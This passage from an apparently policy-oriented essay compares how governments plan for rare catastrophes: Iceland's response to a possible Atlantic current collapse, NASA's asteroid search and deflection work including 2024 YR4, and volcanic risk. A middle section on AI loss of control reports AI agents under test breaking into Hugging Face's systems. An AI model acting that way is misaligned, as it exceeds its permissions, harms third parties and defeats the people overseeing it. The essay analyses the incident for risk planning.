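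Like other methods that play down likelihood, this one treats two events the same if each would bankrupt a firm, even if one is a thousand times more likely than the other. A firm that can afford to protect itself against only one of them needs some idea of the odds.

The test also has to measure the relevant kind of damage. *AMOC collapse is a nightmare for the United Kingdom* (ten Brinke, 2026) describes a study of five unlikely but plausible climate scenarios for Britain, including major eruptions and a collapse of the Atlantic current. In the study, the eruptions caused five years of cooling and lower rainfall but had relatively little effect on droughts, river flow and extreme heat. These results are useful to a water company but of little use for judging the risk to food, because the greatest danger to Britain from an eruption might be failed harvests in the countries that supply it.

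#### Plans with triggers

In a plan with triggers, officials decide in advance what they will do if they observe something specific. For example, a government might agree to order cold-tolerant seed if the Atlantic current's average flow over a year falls below a certain level. Officials can argue about the level before anyone is frightened or has money at stake. They can also put off most of the spending until it looks necessary.

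It is hard to choose a trigger that is neither too sensitive nor too slow. Suppose natural variation alone takes the current below the chosen level in 5% of years. If the years were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm over thirty years would be 79%. Requiring two low years in a row would reduce that to about 7%, but would add a year's delay. The years probably aren't independent, since slow changes in the ocean can last for several years, so the true chance of a false alarm under the two-year rule would be higher than 7%.

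The main measurements of the current also become available only about two years after the instruments make them, according to *AMOC Observation as Critical Infrastructure* (Gunnarsson, Chafik and colleagues, 2026). If the flow were low in 2027 and 2028, officials using the two-year rule might not find out until the end of 2030. That could be soon enough to order seed but too late to prevent the collapse if the current had already passed a point of no return.

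A trigger also fails if nobody pays for the measurements. RAPID, a line of instruments across the Atlantic at the latitude of southern Florida, has operated since 2004. OSNAP, further north, has operated since 2014 and depends on five countries, and the United States provides about half the support. In May 2026, Gunnarsson and colleagues judged that both could be in serious trouble within eighteen months. One Dutch scientist had kept the Netherlands' share of OSNAP going for twelve years by repeatedly winning competitive grants. The Scottish government had already stopped running another set of instruments, between the Faroe Islands and Shetland, for lack of money.

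Restarting one of the main ocean observation systems would probably take years, and a gap would make slow trends harder to see. It might therefore be worthwhile for Iceland to help pay for another country's instruments. The European Union has set aside €50 million to coordinate ocean observation, but that money isn't for running the instruments.

Triggers work better when scientists can measure the danger directly and early enough to act, as they can with many asteroids. They are least useful for events with no warning signs, such as a sudden attack.

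### How the Atlantic current became a security risk

Iceland has raised the attention it gives to a possible collapse of the AMOC, a system of Atlantic Ocean currents, by several steps, although scientists still disagree about how likely a collapse is. According to the Swedish weather service's page *Nordic report highlights risks linked to AMOC tipping* (SMHI, 2026), scientists in the last major UN climate assessment judged that the AMOC was very likely to slow down, but had medium confidence that it would not collapse abruptly and completely before 2100. On that evidence, a collapse this century looked like a wild card.

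Later studies disagree about how likely the current is to collapse. A study by Britain's Met Office and the University of Exeter examined 34 climate models under extreme warming (Insurance Journal, 2025). The current weakened but did not completely collapse in any of them, because winds in the Southern Ocean kept drawing deep water to the surface. *Atlantic current system AMOC now looks far more likely to collapse* reports an estimate that the current will slow by 42% to 58% by 2100, which the researchers consider almost certain to end in collapse.

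These findings are less contradictory than they seem. SMHI describes a serious possibility that the current will pass a tipping point before 2100 and then almost completely collapse during the following century. A simulation that ends in 2100 might show a weak but working current whether or not it had passed the tipping point. For a government, the date of the tipping point may matter more than the date of the collapse, because the collapse can't be prevented after the tipping point.

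In August 2025, new research led Iceland's climate minister, Jóhann Páll Jóhannsson, to brief the government. The following month, the country's National Security Council designated the possible collapse of a system of Atlantic Ocean currents as a security risk, according to Paddison, in *A crucial system of ocean currents may be on course to collapse*. It had never done this before for an effect of climate change. Jóhannsson told Withers and Jacobsen (2025), in *Iceland sees security risk, existential threat in Atlantic Ocean current's possible collapse*, that ministries would coordinate their response and were working on a disaster preparedness policy. They were looking at energy, food, infrastructure and international transport.

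Iceland then held an exercise on 15 October 2026, in which officials from across the government worked through a scenario of an ocean current collapsing (Phelan, 2026, *Iceland Is War-Gaming an Ocean Current Collapse*). It was reportedly the fourth in a series run with two British universities. About 100 experts took part in the wider set of exercises, which showed Europe and the United States to be badly prepared, according to *100 experts wargamed the collapse of a vital Atlantic current* (Niranjan, 2026). Laybourn and colleagues consider the exercises effective at helping people understand the risk and decide what to do about it. But they designed the exercises themselves, and it is too early to know whether the participants will change any plans.

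Iceland has since put more money into ocean monitoring. However, *Iceland Puts More Money Into Ocean Monitoring* (Teige, 2026) notes that the government still can't say what a collapse would cost the country. It therefore can't calculate an expected annual loss, even if scientists agree on a probability. That is a good reason to study the effects on fishing, shipping and farming before funding a large programme.

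Other governments have looked at the same science and done less. Norway wanted more research before deciding whether to call the collapse a security risk. Britain cited reports that an abrupt collapse was unlikely this century and paid for research on tipping points. Only two of the 91 countries that have sent national climate adaptation plans to the United Nations mention the current, according to Phelan. Iceland hasn't submitted a plan.

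Some of this difference is reasonable. Iceland would be near the centre of the cooling, might be surrounded by sea ice and depends heavily on fishing. A country near the edge of the cooling could accept the same probability and still spend less per person. But monsoon rains in West Africa and India could also weaken, so lower risk doesn't fully explain the lack of plans elsewhere.

The Icelandic case also shows that a government can act before scientists agree on how likely a catastrophe is. Stefan Rahmstorf, a German oceanographer, told Paddison that a shutdown "cannot be considered a low likelihood risk anymore". The Nordic report described it as unlikely but still a real and significant threat. Putting someone in charge of the risk, supporting the measurements and running exercises make sense whichever view is right. Cutting emissions faster would reduce the risk itself, but Iceland emits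 far too little carbon dioxide to do that alone. It has asked its neighbours to cooperate on monitoring and planning, and Arctic Portal's *Iceland receives strong support for AMOC initiative at Nordic ministers meeting* reports that they responded positively.

### When an AI system escapes control

Loss of control of AI systems is another danger that many people once regarded as very unlikely. It means that people can no longer direct or stop a system effectively. The phrase covers events of very different sizes, which makes it hard to place on any step. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, divide them into three degrees:

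- **Deviation** causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain.
- **Bounded loss of control** does great damage, and containing it is difficult and possibly very expensive.
- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

Small incidents of loss of control have now happened, so not every form of it is hypothetical. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. The incident seems closer to a deviation than to the more serious degrees of loss of control, since it did no known damage on a national scale.

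Officials had begun to pay attention before that. By November 2025, California had enacted a law requiring developers of the most advanced AI systems to report critical safety incidents, including loss of control, starting in January 2026. The European Union had told companies, in its code of practice for general-purpose AI, to assess and reduce the risk, and two US senators had proposed that the Department of Energy evaluate how likely loss of control was.

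Forecasts of the worst AI outcomes still vary widely. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave about 2%. Spread evenly over the period, those are about 1 in 600 and 1 in 3,600 per year. The forecasts cover misuse by people as well as loss of control, and nobody can check them yet. Still, the experts' yearly figure is close to that for a magnitude-7 eruption, and both groups underestimated how quickly AI would improve.

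Stix and colleagues go further and argue that society is highly unlikely to avoid a loss-of-control threat forever. Their argument is theoretical, and they don't estimate a probability or a timeframe. An event with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year is more likely than not to happen within 700 years, so the claim that a threat will eventually occur is a poor guide to how much a government should spend on it this decade.

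Counting incidents could help more. Suppose AI systems escape control in a small way ten times a year, and each escape has a 1 in 10,000 chance of becoming a national emergency. The yearly chance of an emergency is then about 0.1%. If companies used ten times as many agents with the same safeguards, it would be about 1%. The 1 in 10,000 figure is a guess, as such figures usually are for near misses, and it might be much higher for more capable systems. Regulators could at least check whether escapes were becoming more frequent or harder to stop.

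The three degrees call for different amounts of attention. Companies and regulators can deal with deviations through ordinary risk management, because there are incidents to count and weaknesses to fix. A bounded loss of control needs someone in government responsible for it, a plan for stopping the systems involved, and exercises with the companies that run them. Nobody could recover from a strict loss of control, so money spent on that danger has to go towards prevention.

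Some precautions would help against all three. Stix and colleagues recommend limiting where companies use an AI system, what it can affect and what it has permission to do. For example, a system that books hospital appointments doesn't need access to prescriptions. A hospital could withhold that access without deciding whether the probability of human extinction is 1 in 600 or 1 in a million.

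## How asteroid impact gained a programme of its own

Asteroid impact is one of the few wild cards for which governments have funded a programme, despite its low probability. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord puts the chance of an asteroid one to ten kilometres wide hitting the Earth at 1 in 6,000 in an average century, or about 1 in 600,000 a year. Britain's 2019 probability cut-off would have excluded anything so unlikely, and American officials left asteroids out of their national risk assessment in 2011. By then NASA, the US space agency, had been searching for dangerous asteroids for more than a decade.

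### From a layer of clay to a law

In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his son Walter, a geologist, and two chemists reported unusually high levels of iridium in a thin layer of clay formed when the dinosaurs died out. Iridium is rare in the Earth's crust but more common in asteroids. They concluded that an asteroid about ten kilometres wide had hit the planet and thrown up enough dust to darken the sky. Many geologists doubted this, but the case became much stronger in 1991, when researchers identified a crater of about the right age and size under the coast of Mexico.

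In July 1994 more than twenty pieces of the comet Shoemaker–Levy 9 struck Jupiter over about a week. Astronomers had predicted the collisions a year earlier, so they had telescopes ready. They saw dark marks as wide as the Earth. That year a committee of the House of Representatives asked NASA to catalogue, within ten years, every comet and asteroid over a kilometre wide that crosses the Earth's orbit. NASA took four years to set up an office for the work, according to *NASA's Efforts to Identify Near-Earth Objects and Mitigate Hazards*, a 2014 audit by the agency's inspector general.

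In 1998 NASA adopted the goal of finding, within a decade, 90% of near-Earth objects (asteroids and comets whose orbits bring them close to Earth's) over a kilometre wide. Astronomers met the goal a few years late. By 2011 they had found 911 of the estimated 980 or so asteroids of that size. The search cost only about $4 million in 2009.

In 2005, Congress gave NASA the harder goal of finding 90% of objects at least 140 metres wide, which could devastate a region, by the end of 2020. The first reason Congress gave, recorded in the U.S. Code's *National and Commercial Space Programs*, was that many scientists thought an asteroid or comet had killed the dinosaurs. A few years later, the National Academies' *Interim Report on Near-Earth Object Surveys and Hazard Mitigation Strategies* found that the administration had not requested new funds to meet the goal and Congress had not granted any.

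The budget grew to about $40 million in 2014, but NASA still missed the deadline. The astronomer Amy Mainzer told a House hearing that its telescopes weren't sensitive enough, according to the Space Foundation's *From Detection to Deflection*. NASA OIG's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025) reports that NASA had found only about 45% of the objects by April 2025. In 2020, astronomers found an asteroid 50 to 200 metres wide only after it had passed closer to Earth than the Moon is.

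NASA is building NEO Surveyor, a space telescope that will look for the heat of asteroids too dark to see easily in ordinary light. NASA delayed the planned launch from 2026 to 2028 for lack of funds, which helped raise the estimated cost from $1 billion to $1.6 billion. In May 2026 engineers were assembling and testing the telescope for a launch no earlier than September 2027, according to NASA's *Near-Earth Object Surveyor* (2026). The telescope should take 10 to 12 years to reach the 90% goal, so unless other new telescopes speed up the search, NASA will reach it in about 2037 at the earliest, about 17 years after the 2020 deadline.

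### Pushing an asteroid

NASA tested a way to deflect asteroids on 26 September 2022, when it crashed a spacecraft called DART into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 metres wide that posed no threat to the Earth. NASA chose Dimorphos because it circles a larger asteroid, so astronomers could measure the effect by timing its orbit. The crash shortened the orbit, which had taken 11 hours and 55 minutes, by about 33 minutes. NASA would have counted a change of 73 seconds as a success. Rock thrown off by the crash acted like rocket exhaust and more than tripled the push. The mission cost about $325 million.

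Even so, DART changed the speed of Dimorphos by only about 2.7 millimetres a second. A push that small can protect the Earth only if it comes early. When an asteroid on a roughly circular path around the Sun changes speed, the length of its year changes too, so it drifts further from its old position with every lap. The drift is about three times the change in speed multiplied by the time. After 25 years, or 790 million seconds, the same push would give

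3 × 0.0027 m/s × 790,000,000 s ≈ 6,400 km,

which is the Earth's radius. A heavier spacecraft, or several, could do it faster. But with only one year's warning, the push would have to be 25 times as strong, so deflection depends on finding the asteroid decades ahead.

### How looking made the risk smaller

The search lowered the estimated danger from large asteroids long before DART, without moving a single one. At first, any of the roughly 920 asteroids in Ord's category might have been on course for the Earth. Once astronomers have tracked an asteroid for long enough, they can usually calculate its path for the next century. Ord estimates that they have found about 95% of these asteroids, and none of those is due to hit within a hundred years. Only the missing 5% still count, so the chance of an impact in the next century is

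1/6,000 × 0.05 = 1/120,000.

Astronomers have learned that this century is probably safe, but the average century is as dangerous as ever, because asteroids' orbits shift over long periods and some that are harmless today will eventually hit Earth. Astronomers can't always predict much further ahead. Asteroid 1950 DA, which is over a kilometre wide, still has a small chance of hitting in 2880 and remains on the European Space Agency's risk list, according to ESA's *Newsletter March 2025* (2025). The search also misses comets that come from the outer solar system once in thousands of years.

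The search had about a 1 in 6,300 chance of finding an asteroid on course to hit Earth this century. The estimated risk would then have jumped to nearly 100%, and governments would probably have had decades to deflect the asteroid. Most of the lives the search could be expected to save depended on that unlikely case. An all-clear saves nobody directly, but it shows that governments don't need to build a defence against very large asteroids yet.

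### Asteroid 2024 YR4

On 27 December 2024 a telescope in Chile detected an asteroid that had passed the Earth two days earlier. It was well under 140 metres wide, so NASA's legal goal didn't cover it. Astronomers named it 2024 YR4 and soon found that it might hit the Earth on 22 December 2032.

| Date in 2025 | Estimated chance of hitting the Earth | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 27 January | 1.2% | The estimate passed 1%, and three centres compared their calculations |
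| 29 January | 1.3% | Astronomers sent the United Nations a formal warning |
| 18 February | 3.1% | The estimate peaked |
| 21 February | Below 1% | Astronomers kept checking before giving the all-clear |
| 23 February | 0.004% | The all-clear followed the next day |
| 8 March | Zero | Orbit specialists formally ruled out an impact in 2032 |

Most of these figures come from the *Final Notification* (2025) of the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), which links observatories and orbit specialists around the world. *Coordinated Planetary Defence in action* (Faggioli, Fenucci and colleagues, 2025) gives the date of the final exclusion.

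The nearest precedent was Apophis, an asteroid about 375 metres wide that had an impact probability of almost 3% in December 2004. That scare lasted only a few days, until astronomers found the asteroid in older images. The 2025 alert lasted longer, and observers had to work harder as 2024 YR4 faded. *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026) describes how a full Moon stopped observations for about a week in February. Afterwards, only some of the world's largest telescopes could still make useful measurements. IAWN helped observers avoid duplicating work and made sure that nobody relied on a single telescope.

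#### The thresholds

IAWN works with the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG), where space agencies discuss how to respond to an impact threat. In 2017 they agreed on three triggers for action, which appear in SMPAG's *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat*.

| Action | Chance of impact | Size | Time to impact | Did 2024 YR4 qualify? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
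| Warn governments and the public | Over 1% | Over 10 metres | Any | Yes |
| Begin preparing on the ground | Over 10% | Over 20 metres | Within 20 years | No |
| Begin planning space missions | Over 1% | Over 50 metres | Within 50 years | Arguably, but the group waited |

The groups set the warning threshold at a 1% chance of impact as a compromise between alarming people needlessly and telling them too late. They set a low minimum size for ground preparations because an asteroid about 18 metres wide had injured more than 1,000 people around Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013.

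2024 YR4 was the first asteroid to set off a formal IAWN warning. In *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025), IAWN estimated its width at 40 to 90 metres and expected an impact to cause blast damage up to 50 kilometres away. The places at risk lay along a line from the eastern Pacific through northern South America and Africa to South Asia. UN officials passed the warning on to member states.

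A few days later, IAWN's steering committee agreed that IAWN would issue its next notice if the chance of impact rose above 10%, fell below 1%, or was still above 1% when the asteroid faded from view in about April (*20th Meeting of the Steering Committee*, 2025). The chance fell below 1%, and IAWN sent out the all-clear.

The trigger for planning space missions was less clear-cut. SMPAG was running an exercise about a hypothetical asteroid when the real one appeared. The group met on 5 and 6 February and decided it was too early for immediate action, according to its *Summary of the 24th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* (2025). The probability of impact was high enough, but nobody yet knew whether the asteroid was more than 50 metres wide.

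When astronomers can measure only an asteroid's brightness, the agreed rules let them treat an absolute magnitude of 26 as a width of about 50 metres. Lower magnitudes mean brighter and usually larger asteroids, and 2024 YR4 had a magnitude of about 24. On a literal reading of the rules, SMPAG should have started planning. In March, the James Webb Space Telescope measured the asteroid at about 60 metres, give or take 7.

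Waiting did no harm in this case. IAWN's specialists already thought that the probability would most likely fall below 0.1%, and a few weeks mattered little almost eight years before the possible impact. Waiting would have been a more serious choice if the probability had risen to 20% by April, because astronomers expected to lose sight of the asteroid from then until 2028. According to *2024 YR4* (2026), a paper on older images that might show the asteroid, 2028 would have been too late to start preparing a deflection mission.

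Alerts of this kind will nearly always be false. Asteroids of this size hit about once in 5,000 years. Farnocchia (2025) points out in *Potential impactor 2024 YR4* that if 1% estimates are accurate, a hundred asteroids reach a 1% chance of impact for every one that hits, which gives one alert about every fifty years. Better telescopes should make alerts more frequent. Richard Binzel, who devised the scale astronomers use to rate asteroid threats, expects low ratings to become common and not very newsworthy (*'That's impact probability zero folks!' Earth safe from 'city-killer' asteroid 2024 YR4*). That seems healthy as long as somebody still follows up each alert.

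#### Why the chance rose before it fell

Astronomers could only narrow down the position of 2024 YR4 in 2032 to a long, thin strip, and the Earth lay within it. Suppose the strip is 1,000,000 kilometres long and the asteroid is equally likely to be anywhere in it. The Earth is about 12,700 kilometres across, so it covers about 1.3% of the strip, and that is the chance of impact. If new observations shorten the strip to 400,000 kilometres and the Earth is still inside, the chance rises to about 3.2%. If later observations shorten the strip again and leave the Earth outside, the chance falls to zero.

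ESA's estimate of the probability that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth peaked at 2.8%, and observations from a large telescope in Chile halved it the next day. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) describes this rise and fall as a well-understood pattern.

If the 3.1% estimate was sound, there was a 96.9% chance that it would eventually drop to zero and a 3.1% chance that it would reach 100%. People who had watched the figure rise for weeks could easily have expected it to keep rising.

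#### The Moon

After astronomers ruled out an impact on the Earth, 2024 YR4 still had about a 4% chance of hitting the Moon on the same day in 2032. Debris from the Moon could have damaged satellites around the Earth. The warning thresholds weren't designed for this risk, and Faggioli and colleagues suggest routinely assessing lunar impacts.

Most astronomers expected to wait until 2028 for an answer. But in February 2026 a team used the Webb telescope to find the asteroid again, when it was fainter than any near-Earth object anyone had seen before. The results, from de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues (2026), in *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*, also show where the 4% came from. Along one line through the Earth, the older estimate put the asteroid 269,000 kilometres away, with a standard error of 23,000. It would hit the Moon only if it passed through a stretch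 2,630 kilometres wide, slightly nearer the Earth. The height of the standard bell curve there is about 0.36, so the chance was

(2,630 ÷ 23,000) × 0.36 ≈ 4%.

The new estimate was 280,610 kilometres, with a standard error of 720. That is about 20,000 kilometres, or 28 standard errors, outside the stretch. The asteroid should pass about 22,900 kilometres from the Moon's centre. De Wit and colleagues also ruled out an Earth impact for the next hundred years.

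### What helped asteroids get a programme

Large asteroids can be counted, so Congress could ask NASA to find 90% of them, and auditors could later report that it had found 45% of the smaller ones. A country's readiness for a year of failed harvests can't be expressed as a percentage in this way. The asteroid search was also cheap to start, because astronomers could use existing telescopes and old images. Deflection offered a way to respond if they found an asteroid heading for Earth, and NASA already knew how to build spacecraft.

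NASA was a natural choice to run the programme but was not always eager to do so. In May 2025 only one full-time civil servant, with help from one contractor, still oversaw its planetary defence office. The inspector general had found a similar weakness in 2014.

Films probably mattered less than people assume. *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* came out in 1998, the year NASA adopted its first search goal, but the House committee had asked for the catalogue four years earlier. Two big films about volcanoes, *Dante's Peak* and *Volcano*, came out in 1997, and no comparable programme followed. The collisions with Jupiter are a better explanation, since they showed people who had found the subject ridiculous that such impacts happen. But they can't have started the process, because Congress had already asked NASA to study the danger in 1990. Public support may have helped sustain the funding. In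 a 2023 Pew survey, six in ten Americans said that monitoring asteroids should be a top priority for NASA.

### Volcanoes are the likelier danger

Cassidy and Mani estimated in *Nature* that large eruptions are hundreds of times more likely over the next century than asteroid and comet impacts with comparable effects on the climate. The ratio depends on which events one compares. A magnitude-7 eruption would probably do less harm than an asteroid over a kilometre wide, so a magnitude-8 eruption may be a fairer comparison. Jonathan Rougier and colleagues estimated in 2018 that magnitude-8 eruptions happen about once in 17,000 years, with a range of about 5,000 to 48,000 years.

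| | Asteroid 1–10 km wide | Magnitude-7 eruption | Magnitude-8 eruption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance in an average century | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 6 | About 1 in 170 |
| Chance in the next century | 1 in 120,000 | 1 in 6 | About 1 in 170 |
| Can people prevent it? | Probably, with decades of warning | No | No |
| Programme aimed at worldwide effects | Search and deflection | None | None |

On these figures, a magnitude-8 eruption was about 35 times as likely as the asteroid impact before the search and is now about 700 times as likely. Even at the low end of Rougier's range, it would be about 250 times as likely.

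NEO Surveyor and DART together cost over $1.9 billion. That would have funded the US Geological Survey's volcano programme for about 55 years at its early-2020s budget of very roughly $35 million a year. The volcano programme mainly warns people and aircraft near American volcanoes, and doesn't prepare anyone for the poor harvests a large eruption could cause on the other side of the world.

The ranking supports the objection that the asteroid programme got its money because asteroids are vivid and tractable, not because they were the greatest danger. But tractability is a good reason to spend money, as a calculation with invented losses shows. Suppose the asteroid would cost the world $100 trillion and a magnitude-7 eruption would cost $2 trillion. Before the search, the expected annual loss from the asteroid was about $167 million, and a programme that prevented 90% of that would save $150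 million a year. The expected annual loss from the eruption is $3.6 billion, over twenty times as much, but a programme that could prevent only 4% of it would save slightly less than the asteroid programme.

The objection is stronger when applied to future spending. Now that astronomers have found most of the large asteroids, the expected annual loss from the rest is only about $8 million on the same assumptions. The benefit of new spending would have to come mainly from finding smaller asteroids, which hit more often but would devastate a region at most. Governments have hardly tried even the cheapest measures against volcanic eruptions. Spending an extra $10 million a year on these measures would be worthwhile if it prevented just 0.3% of the loss from a magnitude-7 eruption.
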